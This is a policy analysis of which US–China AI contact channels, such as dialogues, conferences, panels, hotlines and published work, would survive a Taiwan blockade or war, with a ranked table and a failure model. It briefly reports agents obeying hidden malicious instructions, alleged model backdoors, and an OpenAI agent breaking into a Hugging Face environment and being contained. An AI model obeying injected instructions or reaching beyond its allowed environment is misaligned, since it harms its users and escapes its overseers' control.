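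The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026 followed a similar course. The conference had effectively barred papers from companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Senior researchers resigned in protest, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter reports that scientists were unsure whether staff of sanctioned institutions could still edit or review. When NeurIPS corrected the policy, it said the new text was consistent with the policies of other scientific bodies, including IEEE.

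Both bodies had misjudged American law or weren't sure what it required, and both lifted their restrictions in less than a week. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that scientists on both sides want to keep working together and will protest when lawyers get in the way.

But these quick reversals depended on peacetime conditions. In 2019 IEEE got a favourable answer from the US government within days. During a blockade, the same officials would be writing new sanctions and might take months to reply. The lawyers' concerns might also be justified, in which case a conference organiser could exclude most Chinese institutions immediately and have no reason to apologise or reverse the decision days later.

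### Panels with members from both countries

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's risks, is another way for some of the same scientists to stay in touch. Bengio chairs it, and Yao, Zhang and Russell are among its senior advisers. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Much of the contact is through comments on drafts, which advisers can email without travelling.

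The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026. The US voted against the appointments, though the panel includes two Americans and two Chinese. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a presentation of the panel's annual report in Geneva on July 6. The US took part in the wider UN meeting only at "working level", sending an adviser from the White House science office, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

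A war would not automatically end either panel. Countries at war usually remain in the UN, and the UN would keep paying for staff and meeting rooms. But the Chinese members would still need permission to travel and speak freely, and an American member could be questioned at home about working with the enemy.

A third group of scientists met in Singapore in May 2026, a month after the London meeting, to agree on research priorities for AI safety. Nine of the 14 steering committee members listed in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) had already taken part in IDAIS, including its four founders.

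Many of these nominally separate scientific channels rely on the same small group of people. If Beijing stopped Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan (a governance scholar at Tsinghua) and a few of their colleagues from taking part, it would damage IDAIS, the Singapore meetings and the International AI Safety Report at the same time. Younger researchers could take their places, but few know senior officials as well, and they have more to lose.

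### Contact that needs no consent

A scientist in Beijing can read an American paper without an invitation, a visa or any contact with its author. The Chinese think-tank scholars who cited the Mythos model in May 2026, for example, also drew on the International AI Safety Report, and they didn't need a meeting to learn its findings.

Published work is the hardest contact for a war to cut, because a government would have to stop people from reading it almost everywhere. China has blocked the model-hosting site Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers still get many of the same models from mirror sites. A researcher in Singapore can forward a paper to either country, and copies saved before the war can be read without any connection.

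Testers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a paper because they can download the model and examine it on their own computers. The US government's CAISI did this in 2025 with models from DeepSeek and found that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI could repeat such tests during a war on any model it had already downloaded.

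Researchers in each country rely on models from the other. In the same NeurIPS count, Wired found that 63 papers by authors at American organisations used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese researchers often used Llama, from the American company Meta.

The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers can't examine them the way Americans can examine DeepSeek's, and have to rely on what American companies write about their own safety tests. If most Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models during a crisis, Washington would learn much more about Chinese AI from those models than Beijing would learn about American AI.

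People at the London meeting were worried that releases of leading open-weight models are "irreversible", and they wanted developers to delay some releases until they had assessed the risks. Irreversibility also makes this contact so hard to cut, because scientists can keep useful models through a war, but criminals can keep dangerous ones just as easily.

### Questions a paper can't answer

Suppose that during a blockade of Taiwan, a Chinese laboratory publishes a paper describing a model's ability to find flaws in power-grid software. American officials could read it as a safety warning, a boast or a threat. The researchers may have submitted it months earlier with no thought of the crisis. In peacetime an American colleague could email them to ask what they meant, but a reader who has only the paper can't find out.

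Even a carefully prepared text can mislead. In the English version of the London statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation that Tsinghua University published lowers the first figure to hundreds of billions and raises the second to tens of millions. This is almost certainly a mistake, and one message to the organisers would settle it. But a reader who couldn't send that message during a war might wonder whether the Chinese signatories had agreed to something different.

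Scientists also can't use a published paper to warn some people before others. If a Chinese scientist discovered that a widely used model contained a hidden way for attackers to take control of it, publishing the discovery would tell the attackers too. The scientist would need a private channel to warn American users first.

War would also reduce what both countries publish. Chinese officials could tell laboratories to stop releasing papers and models. Washington could restrict exports of the weights of leading American models. The Biden administration issued such a rule for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. Even without an order, companies might stop publishing because none would want to be blamed for helping the enemy.

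Scientists have imposed this kind of secrecy on themselves before. American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940, while their country was still at peace. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed from foreign journals that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

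In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. In a war over Taiwan, American analysts would probably infer a secret weapons project if China's best AI laboratories stopped publishing. They could easily be wrong, since a nervous official or a power cut might also explain the silence. Older papers and models would remain available, but AI changes so quickly that after a year of war they would reveal little about what either side was building.

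## Dialogues among think tanks, former officials and companies

The scientists at IDAIS sign public statements. Participants in most other private US–China talks on AI publish much less, and they are mainly former officials, retired officers and policy scholars. They know less than the scientists about how models work, but more of them have worked in a ministry or still have friends in one.

### The dialogues known to exist

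The best-documented series is the dialogue between Brookings and CISS at Tsinghua. More than 40 members of the two teams met in Munich for the 14th round, according to CISS (*CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"*, 2026).

A second series deals with military AI. It met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper with 22 recommended practices for testing military AI, which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished that December. The white paper probably came from the same series, since the Americans had gone to Thailand to finalise standards for such testing.

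Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also convenes Track 2 dialogues between AI experts, but his biography in Singer (2026) lists no partners or dates. Carnegie has written reports with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, 2026). Concordia AI does not appear to run a regular US–China dialogue of its own.

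Other dialogues cover AI as one subject among several. Chinese government agencies and think tanks met the Asia Society and other Americans in Beijing in August, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Former officials, academics and people from industry discuss AI at the meetings that produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A strategic security dialogue supported by CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that promotes exchanges with the United States, has covered AI's effect on nuclear weapons.

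| Host outside China | Chinese partner | Funder | Start and frequency | Last confirmed meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | CISS, Tsinghua University | Minderoo Foundation, Berggruen Institute | 2019; about two rounds a year | Munich, February 11–12, 2026 |
| Military AI series, probably linked to the non-governmental group INHR | Unclear | Unclear | About 2018; irregular | Thailand, May 2024 |
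| Carnegie Endowment | CISS for a 2024 dialogue whose title doesn't mention AI; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 2024 |
| Asia Society (Track 1.5) | Government agencies and think tanks | Unclear | 2023; three meetings | Beijing, August 25, 2026 |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | China-U.S. Green Fund | Unclear | Eight rounds by 2025 | Beijing, October 28–31, 2025 |
| Inter Mediate, a British mediation group | Grandview Institute | CUSEF gives support | Three meetings | Beijing, probably late 2025 |
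| Shaikh Group, a mediation group | Tsinghua and state-backed institutes | Unclear | July 2023; two meetings | Geneva, October 2023 |

The table leaves out broad dialogues on US–China relations, such as the annual one that Thornton and Sparkman (2026) summarise.

The table lists only dialogues that have become public, and there is no way to know how many others exist. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met for several years before they published anything. The Americans who went to Thailand asked DefenseScoop to hold its story until the meeting was over. The Geneva meetings became public only because people who knew about them talked to the Financial Times.

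### Inside the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at an international forum in Beijing. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about a dialogue, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, describes this in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalls worrying about an arms race between two countries that hardly talked to each other about AI.

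Neither institution appears to have published rules for choosing members, so the best evidence of how they choose is the names of the members. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 people on the Chinese team, nine of whom have posts at CISS. The others include two retired PLA senior colonels, a specialist in military law, an engineer who studies how people interact with computers, and a member from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to China's civilian intelligence ministry. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

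Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defense, leads the American team. Its members have included a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic. Even in a Track 2 dialogue, it can be hard to say who is outside government. When this one met in Bali in June 2024, a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped to run a session, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

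A round lasts a day or two and usually covers definitions, scenarios and policy. In February 2025 the two teams went through more than 20 terms for AI risks, compared ways of ranking the risks, and simulated the use of AI in military command, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). A year later they focused on loss of control and misuse by non-state actors.

In the early rounds, each team also wrote memos about how AI systems fail, which Meserole thinks were among the most useful work the teams did. If American officers believe that the PLA doesn't understand the dangers of a new AI weapon, they may expect it to deploy the weapon early and decide to hurry their own. A Chinese memo that describes those dangers accurately weakens the case for hurrying, though it can't show that the PLA will act on that understanding.

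Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designs many of the war games. She writes scenarios about accidents that could have happened to either country and never says which one is to blame. When the teams meet in person, she can put Americans and Chinese on the same side to work out how to stop a mistake from becoming a war.

The main publication is a pair of glossaries. Each team wrote its own definitions, so readers can see where the two countries mean different things by the same term. The American glossary, published by Brookings (2024) and extended twice since, defines a catastrophic risk as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. It defines an existential risk as the same harm on a world scale. Many AI safety researchers use "existential" only for human extinction or near-extinction,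 so even two Americans could misunderstand each other. Members of both teams have also written essays on military AI, including Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

The teams had only a few months to meet in person before they moved online during the pandemic. Meserole says it helped a great deal that people already knew one another. Those few months were evidently enough to keep the group working.

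The political freeze of 2022 and 2023 didn't stop the dialogue either. By February 2023, when the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms for the glossary and the American team 42. They had worked out a joint interpretation of 25. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group that September, says definitions gave the two sides something to discuss when more substantive talks had become difficult. Xiao adds that each new round of sanctions made the meetings harder to hold.

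R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, says in the Brookings podcast that it rests on "mutual interest" rather than trust between the governments. His colleague Ryan Hass describes its progress as jagged, with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden improvements.

### What reached the governments

Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials lack the time for such long discussions and rely on outside experts to suggest new directions. He does not claim that the dialogue offers better access than official talks do.

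These dialogues reach the US government mostly through personal contacts. Before the Thailand meeting, the Americans in the military AI series met Pentagon officials to discuss their plans, and were due to report back afterwards. One of them told DefenseScoop that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped the Chinese did something similar. This works less well when the old colleagues have left government. Hass and Edelman served in the Obama administration and Kahl in Biden's, so they probably know fewer people in Trump's.

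Participants have linked the dialogue to the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. Two months later, Kahl said that the dialogue had revealed an agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not quite say that one led to the other. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire and founder of Minderoo, went further at the same event, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

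*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Hass and Kahl at Brookings in April 2024, is the best written evidence. It reports that the teams shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The paper appeared seven months before Lima, so the participants did not invent their agreement afterwards to share the credit.

But the article shows only that the experts agreed before the presidents did. The United States had adopted the principle in 2022 and had spent a year asking China to do the same. Other private experts also had the idea. In February 2024, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested the same commitment as "meaningful symbolism" in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024).

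Forrest's claim about the glossary is weaker. The American glossary appeared only eleven weeks before the Lima summit and has no entry on nuclear decisions. The last round of the dialogue before the summit, held in Venice in October 2024, covered catastrophic risks in armed conflict, but Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists no session specifically about nuclear weapons.

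The dialogue probably made the Lima sentence easier for Beijing to accept. Chinese experts with government ties had time to examine the idea without committing anyone to it, and could tell officials that it was not a trap. Confirming this influence would require a Chinese government document, and no such document is public.

An anonymous participant in the military AI series similarly told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the 2023 Woodside summit without Track 2 dialogues, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. That may be true, but officials had other reasons to take it up. ChatGPT was almost a year old, and both countries had just attended Britain's summit on AI safety.

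The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 count against the larger claim that private talks prepare officials well. Hass calls the Geneva talks "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent more than four years learning what the other side wanted to discuss, and a month earlier Hass and Kahl had written about how official and private talks could inform one another.

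Officials have also influenced the private talks. At the November 2025 round in Dubai, the teams started their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons from the Lima statement, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025).

### Company contacts

In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* repeats the Financial Times' account and adds that the governments knew about the meetings. According to Firstpost (2024), the participants discussed misinformation and threats to society.

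The phrase "Chinese companies" in that headline is misleading. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. American developers were talking to Chinese professors, who could not change how any Chinese company tests its models. It isn't clear whether the Chinese companies declined or were not invited.

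No third Geneva meeting is publicly known, and most of the documented contact since the second has taken place inside other dialogues. Sellitto spoke in Bali about AI companies in the two countries and chaired a session in Munich in 2025. Tsinghua CISS's podcast on the value of private talks, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), included a guest from Alibaba's research institute. Engineers from the two countries also meet at conferences, and some scientists at Chinese companies have signed IDAIS statements.

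Many people want more company staff and engineers in these dialogues. In June 2024 a writer for China-US Focus complained that foreign policy and military people dominated the Track 2 dialogues on AI. Camp and Bachman (2025) make the same argument in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, and want America's national laboratories to help run the meetings. The laboratories have the expertise, but they also work on nuclear weapons, so Chinese engineers might reasonably hesitate to discuss their models with laboratory staff.

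Relations between the companies have since worsened. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a dispute that followed the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had trained their systems on the outputs of American ones, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor. Lawyers at either company could now find several reasons to keep employees from attending the dialogues.

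Practical help is still possible without a meeting. Xiao writes that when an OpenAI agent got into a Hugging Face environment, an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. The model was free to download, so nobody had to ask a Chinese company for help during the emergency. But somebody would still have to call the developer to learn what it knows about a new danger.

### Can the Chinese participants speak freely?

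Participants in these dialogues clearly can't speak freely on some subjects. At Brookings' public event in January 2025, a journalist asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI differed. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that Washington had published policies on the subject and that experts were still waiting for comparable ones from China. None of the three Chinese panellists took up the question. One of them, Lu Chuanying, later said that China was restraining itself from an arms race, which he may well believe but could hardly have contradicted.

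The same panellists disagreed openly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking. Lu doubted that current methods would ever produce it, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about the question and that some expect it soon. Chinese experts seem free to argue about technology but much less free to discuss their own armed forces, the subject Americans most want to hear about in a dialogue on national security.

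If the same retired colonels agree every year that nobody wants an accident, the Americans could conclude without good evidence that the PLA is careful with AI. The colonels no longer command anything, and the officers who do don't take part. The China Focus essay describes a similar doubt in joint research, where Western authors can't easily tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or a state message.

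Critics also worry about leaks. A brief from IAPS warns that Track 2 talks could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how capable a country's systems are. It recommends keeping to subjects where neither is likely. Discussing definitions from public documents is fairly safe. Discussing in detail how testers get a model to reveal its hacking skills would be much riskier, though that sort of discussion would also most improve safety in both countries.

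The anonymous American in DefenseScoop's article assumes that someone at every meeting has the job of collecting information on the US delegation, but doesn't mind: "We actually want to impart information." A Chinese intelligence officer's report may reach the leadership faster than a professor's memo, so a participant who reports everything can be more useful for sending a message to Beijing than an independent one.

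Restricted speakers can also carry messages in the other direction. The two teams take turns writing scenarios, and Schneider says their choices show which dangers each side takes most seriously. On September 24, 2026, the day before Washington published its fact sheet on the AI incident channel, two CISS scholars discussed the idea of such a channel in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to name the departments responsible and specify which incidents require a warning. A state newspaper would probably not have printed this if Beijing had opposed the channel.

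Participants also depart from approved talking points. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a man the anonymous American calls a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected, he asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The remark was ugly and may have been a joke, but it doesn't sound scripted.

In an exercise in the same series, a software fault caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country had shown beforehand how it tested its weapons. The American thinks this persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond broad principles. The later white paper contains detailed advice on testing and suggests that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents. This supports the claim, but it doesn't show what the PLA does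 with its own weapons.

On balance, the reply to the critics is convincing for messages that Beijing is willing to send or receive, but much less so for facts it wants to hide. Americans who leave a meeting reassured about those facts probably overestimate how much they have learned.

### The same few people

CISS is the Chinese host of the Brookings dialogue and held the 2024 dialogue with Carnegie. It also runs a series with European experts, which Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers. Fu Ying helped found the Brookings dialogue, spoke at its Munich round in 2025 and signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai five months later. Xue Lan, another IDAIS participant, briefed the teams over dinner in Munich.

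Even the wider circle in China is fairly small. In January 2026, CISS held a forum on AI and security with nearly 30 scholars. The institutions named in CGAIG (2026) include the National Defense University and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which both also appear in the biographies of the Brookings dialogue's Chinese members. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a group of internationally connected experts built the Chinese body that deals with foreign AI safety institutes.

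China Focus sees these overlaps as a strength, because people who know each other from one dialogue can keep talking in another if the first one closes. The overlaps help if a funder withdraws or a host loses interest, but not if Beijing tells the participants to stop, a risk the IDAIS scientists also face.

The Brookings dialogue, the best-documented private dialogue on AI, may also depend on a single funder. Hass and Kahl named Minderoo and Berggruen as funders in 2024, but the speakers in January 2025 thanked only Minderoo, an Australian donor whose mining company sells most of its iron ore to China.

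Participants also risk suspicion at home. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and need to be able to talk without worrying about their reputations or future travel. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, where the Brookings dialogue already meets.

American supporters of dialogue can unintentionally worsen the suspicion. Jeannette Chu, one of the former officials who defended the new government talks in July, spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them, Chow reports. That is a good argument for a sceptical American audience, but a Chinese security officer could quote it to a professor who has just asked for permission to attend a dialogue.

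Official talks can give a Chinese professor who takes part in these dialogues some protection. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that a "green light from the top in China" matters, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He was talking about the government dialogue, but scholars can also see whether leaders approve of talks, and they would notice if that approval ended. Official talks aren't strictly necessary, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams began their work more than four years before the governments held any on AI, though they did so quietly and in peacetime.

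## The channels ranked by how early war would cut them

A channel stops when it loses the first support that nothing can replace. Let T1 be the day on which it would lose permission, T2 the day it would lose travel, and so on through the n supports it needs. The channel then lasts until

T = min(T1, T2, ..., Tn)

Suppose a private dialogue would lose permission on day 3 of a blockade, travel on day 10 and money on day 60. It would end on day 3, and doubling its budget would not make it last longer. If the organisers kept permission until day 30, the dialogue would last only a week longer, because it would still end on day 10 for lack of flights.

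A substitute makes only one support last longer. If video calls can replace flights until day 40, losing flights won't end the dialogue before then, but the dialogue still ends on day 3 if it loses permission that day.

Adding up risk scores can give the wrong answer, because a secure budget can't make up for a lost permission. If each of the five supports is scored from 1 (safe) to 5 (about to fail), a channel that scores 5 for permission and 1 for everything else totals 9. A channel that scores 2 on all five totals 10 and looks slightly worse, although nothing is about to stop it.

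### The ranking

Emergency lines need an extra rule because they can go silent for an afternoon and then work again. In the table, a line counts as stopped after more than a week without a substantive reply. Recorded silences lasted either many months or about a week at most, so a threshold of two weeks or a month would give the same ranking.

The most fragile channel comes first. Channels that would stop in the same stage are ordered by how long they would probably take to restore. Confidence refers to the stage in which a channel would stop, and the order within a stage is less certain. The restoration times are based on past suspensions where there are any and are otherwise guesses.

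| Place | Channel | Fails first | Stage | Time to restore | Usefulness in war | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SI Dialogue meetings | Permission | 1 | 3 to 28 months | Low | High |
| 2 | Private meetings held in either country | Travel | 1 | About a year | Low | High |
| 3 | Conferences | Legal cover | 1 | Up to a year, until the next one | Low | Medium |
| 4 | AI incident channel | Working line | 1 | Days if staffed beforehand, months if not | High if someone answers | Low |
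| 5 | Military phone lines | Permission | 1 | A day to ten months | High if someone answers | Low |
| 6 | Joint papers | Legal cover | 2 | A year or more | Very low | Medium |
| 7 | Shared scientific panels | Permission | 2 | Up to a year, until the next report | Low | Low |
| 8 | Private talks in third countries or by video | Permission | 2 | Weeks or months | Medium | Low |
| 9 | Contact between the presidents | Permission | 2 | Hours to six months | Very high | Medium |
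| 10 | The Lima promise on nuclear weapons | Permission | 3 | Years | Medium, but very hard to check | Medium |
| 11 | Published work | Permission | 3 | Weeks | Low | High |

Company contacts have no row because most now take place inside other private dialogues and would end when those do. Calls between theatre commanders would probably end as early as the SI Dialogue, since Beijing cancelled them in 2022 along with the military meetings.

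**Places 1 to 3.** The SI Dialogue comes first because either government can stop it almost immediately. Beijing stopped similar talks in 2022, and Washington called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China in February 2023 because of the balloon, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, that the new working-level contacts suggest an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That may happen in time, but the SI Dialogue has hardly started.

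Private meetings in either country would stop at about the same time, because visitors need to believe they will get home. They would probably resume sooner than official talks, since neither government would have to announce a change of policy. Organisers of large conferences could exclude Chinese institutions on their lawyers' advice within days of new sanctions, as the NeurIPS dispute suggests. Most of these conferences are annual, so an excluded institution can have to wait a year for the next one.

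**Places 4 and 5.** China's record suggests that emergency lines would not be among the last channels cut, even though governments build them for emergencies. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, Beijing refused a call from Defense Secretary Austin. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and his Chinese counterpart did not speak until a video call on December 21 that year, according to Kuramitsu (2024), in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

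The AI incident channel ranks as slightly more fragile because it may not work yet. If a blockade began this winter, there might be nobody to answer a call. Any staff on the Chinese end would probably need approval from the same leadership that left the military lines silent.

**Places 6 to 8.** Two co-authors can keep working by email through a blockade, but new sanctions in Stage 2 could make it illegal to finish their paper without a licence. Joint papers take the longest in this group to recover because many partnerships begin when a student gets a visa to study abroad.

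Scientific panels are harder to rank. Their members can comment on drafts from home, and a neutral body funds the work. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, delegates from both countries were taking part by video in the UN climate panel's session to approve a report. But that session ended within days. A panel's membership is also public, so a Chinese member could come under pressure to resign.

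Private talks come much later in this ranking than one might expect. They continued in 2022 and 2023 while the military lines were silent, and governments sometimes find them useful. Reuters reported that before one of the 2026 summits, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the government dialogue. Private talks rank this late mainly because they can be held by video. Meetings that required a flight to Geneva would belong with conferences in Stage 1.

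**Place 9.** Biden and Xi met in Bali three months after Pelosi's visit, while the military talks were still suspended. China's behaviour during actual fighting is less encouraging. In March 1969, during deadly clashes on the Chinese–Soviet border, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to reach Mao Zedong on a direct telephone line. The Chinese side would not put him through, according to a diplomatic record published by the Wilson Center. Kosygin was also willing to speak to Premier Zhou Enlai but didn't reach him either. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two premiers met at Beijing airport on September 11, at Moscow's request, after another bloody clash in August. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution in 1969, so this case shows what could happen in a war more than what is likely to happen.

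**Places 10 and 11.** The Lima promise needs no contact, and leaders gain little by withdrawing it. The Shenzhen understanding on other military decisions would rank much higher, around joint papers, because jammed drones would strain it in the first days of fighting. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, AsiaOne reports, but a war would strain it much more than that competition does.

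Published work comes last because people can read the copies they already have. Governments could stop new releases in Stage 3 or earlier, but laboratories could start publishing again within weeks of being ordered to.

### How the order fits the events of 2022

The 2022 suspensions only partly test the ranking because the ranking uses them as evidence. They fit its broad pattern, since the measures China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed cut off dealings between officials but not those between private experts or between the presidents.

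The way contact returned gives a better check. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks on November 15, 2023, so permission came back that day, but the other supports took longer:

| Contact | Date it resumed | Time after the presidents agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Video call between the two most senior officers | December 21, 2023 | 36 days |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | January 8, 2024 | 54 days |
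| Maritime safety meetings | April 3, 2024 | 140 days |
| Theatre commanders' call | September 2024 | About ten months |

Senior officers held a call before any meetings resumed, which supports putting the lines below the meetings in Stage 1. The commanders' call fits less well, because it needed no travel but resumed last.

People also go without talking for longer than a formal suspension lasts. The policy coordination talks were suspended for 17 months, but the participants had not met for about 28, because the last talks were in September 2021 (U.S. Department of War, 2024). The maritime talks, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) hosted in Honolulu, had a similar gap. An SI Dialogue that meets once or twice a year could easily go a year without meeting because of a three-month dispute.

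Climate talks fit this ranking worst. Like the SI Dialogue, they were civilian talks between officials, yet the presidents restored them in three months, while the military lines stayed silent for most of 2023. If AI talks recovered as quickly, the SI Dialogue would drop below the private meetings and perhaps below the military lines. The SI Dialogue ranks first partly because the two earlier official dialogues most similar to it, on nuclear arms and on AI in Geneva, each took more than two years to resume in any form.

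Because of the pandemic, the events of 2022 can't show how private meetings in China compare with conferences.

### Short blockades, long wars and missed calls

If China blockaded Taiwan for two weeks and then stopped, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, IDAIS and the SI Dialogue might not have a meeting due in that time. Only the emergency lines would get a real test, and they could be the only channels that visibly failed.

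A six-month blockade without shooting would match the table more closely. The first five channels would probably stop, at least temporarily, and the other six would mostly continue in a weaker form. There would be fewer joint papers as lawyers grew nervous and fewer students got visas. How fast a channel could recover would then matter more than when it stopped, because the two governments might ease the pressure and fall out again several times.

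In a long war, part of the order would reverse. After a few months of heavy fighting, each leader would want to know what terms the other might accept, so the presidents could resume contact even if they had refused each other's calls in the first week. Private go-betweens might start meeting again for the same reason, probably in a neutral capital and with both governments' quiet consent. But the channels at the bottom of the table would lose value. Old papers would describe outdated models, and a government that feared for its nuclear forces would have more reason to abandon the Lima promise.

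If the United States stayed out of the fighting, the channels ranked 6 to 9 might not stop. Washington and Beijing would be in something like a long Stage 1 with sanctions, whatever was happening in Taiwan.

The rank of the military phone lines depends more on how we define stopping than any other channel's does. They are the most fragile channel if a single missed call counts, because they have failed in peacetime, but they drop to about ninth if only a formal suspension counts. Karson and Koh point out that China did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link in 2022 or 2023 but left it dormant.

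The AI incident channel's place is nearly as uncertain, because the channel has no track record and its place depends on how closely it would resemble the military lines. If specialists staffed it and could answer without asking their leaders, it might last into Stage 2. SI Dialogue meetings and published work stay near opposite ends of the table under almost any reasonable assumption about the war.

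### Why several channels may be only one

Whether any of the 11 channels in the table would survive a war depends on whether they fail for separate reasons, so their number alone can give a false sense of safety.

If five channels each had a 30% chance of surviving the first month of a war and failed independently, the chance that all five would fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one would survive about 83% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for the channels in the table.

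Now suppose a shared cause, such as an order from Beijing to stop all contact, ends all five 60% of the time. If the order never comes, each channel survives with a 75% chance. Each channel still has the same 30% chance overall, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. But the chance that at least one survives is now

0.4 × (1 − 0.25^5) ≈ 0.40

The chance has fallen from 83% to 40%, although no single channel has become any riskier.

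Extra channels help very little in the second case:

| Illustrative case | Failures independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five channels | 83% | 40% |
| Six channels | 88% | 40% |
| Ten channels | 97% | 40% |

Reducing the chance of the shared cause from 60% to 50% would raise the figure to 50%, which is more than any number of new dialogues could achieve. A foundation with money for a sixth dialogue at Tsinghua should probably look for a different kind of channel.

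The real channels share several causes of failure. The most important is losing permission from the leadership in Beijing. Much of the private contact also depends on Tsinghua and a small circle of scholars. Official and private talks can depend on the same person too, as Mundie's role shows. If either side stopped trusting such a go-between, an unofficial dialogue and a government negotiation could both suffer in the same week. On the American side, one sweeping sanctions order could alarm lawyers for universities, conferences and foundations all at once.

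The Lima promise and published work don't depend on a Chinese professor answering an email. That makes them a better backup than another private dialogue would be, even though the two sides can't use them to exchange questions and replies.

### What preparation could protect

Five preparations come up often or follow from the supports. By the rule of the weakest support, each helps most where it protects the support that would fail first.

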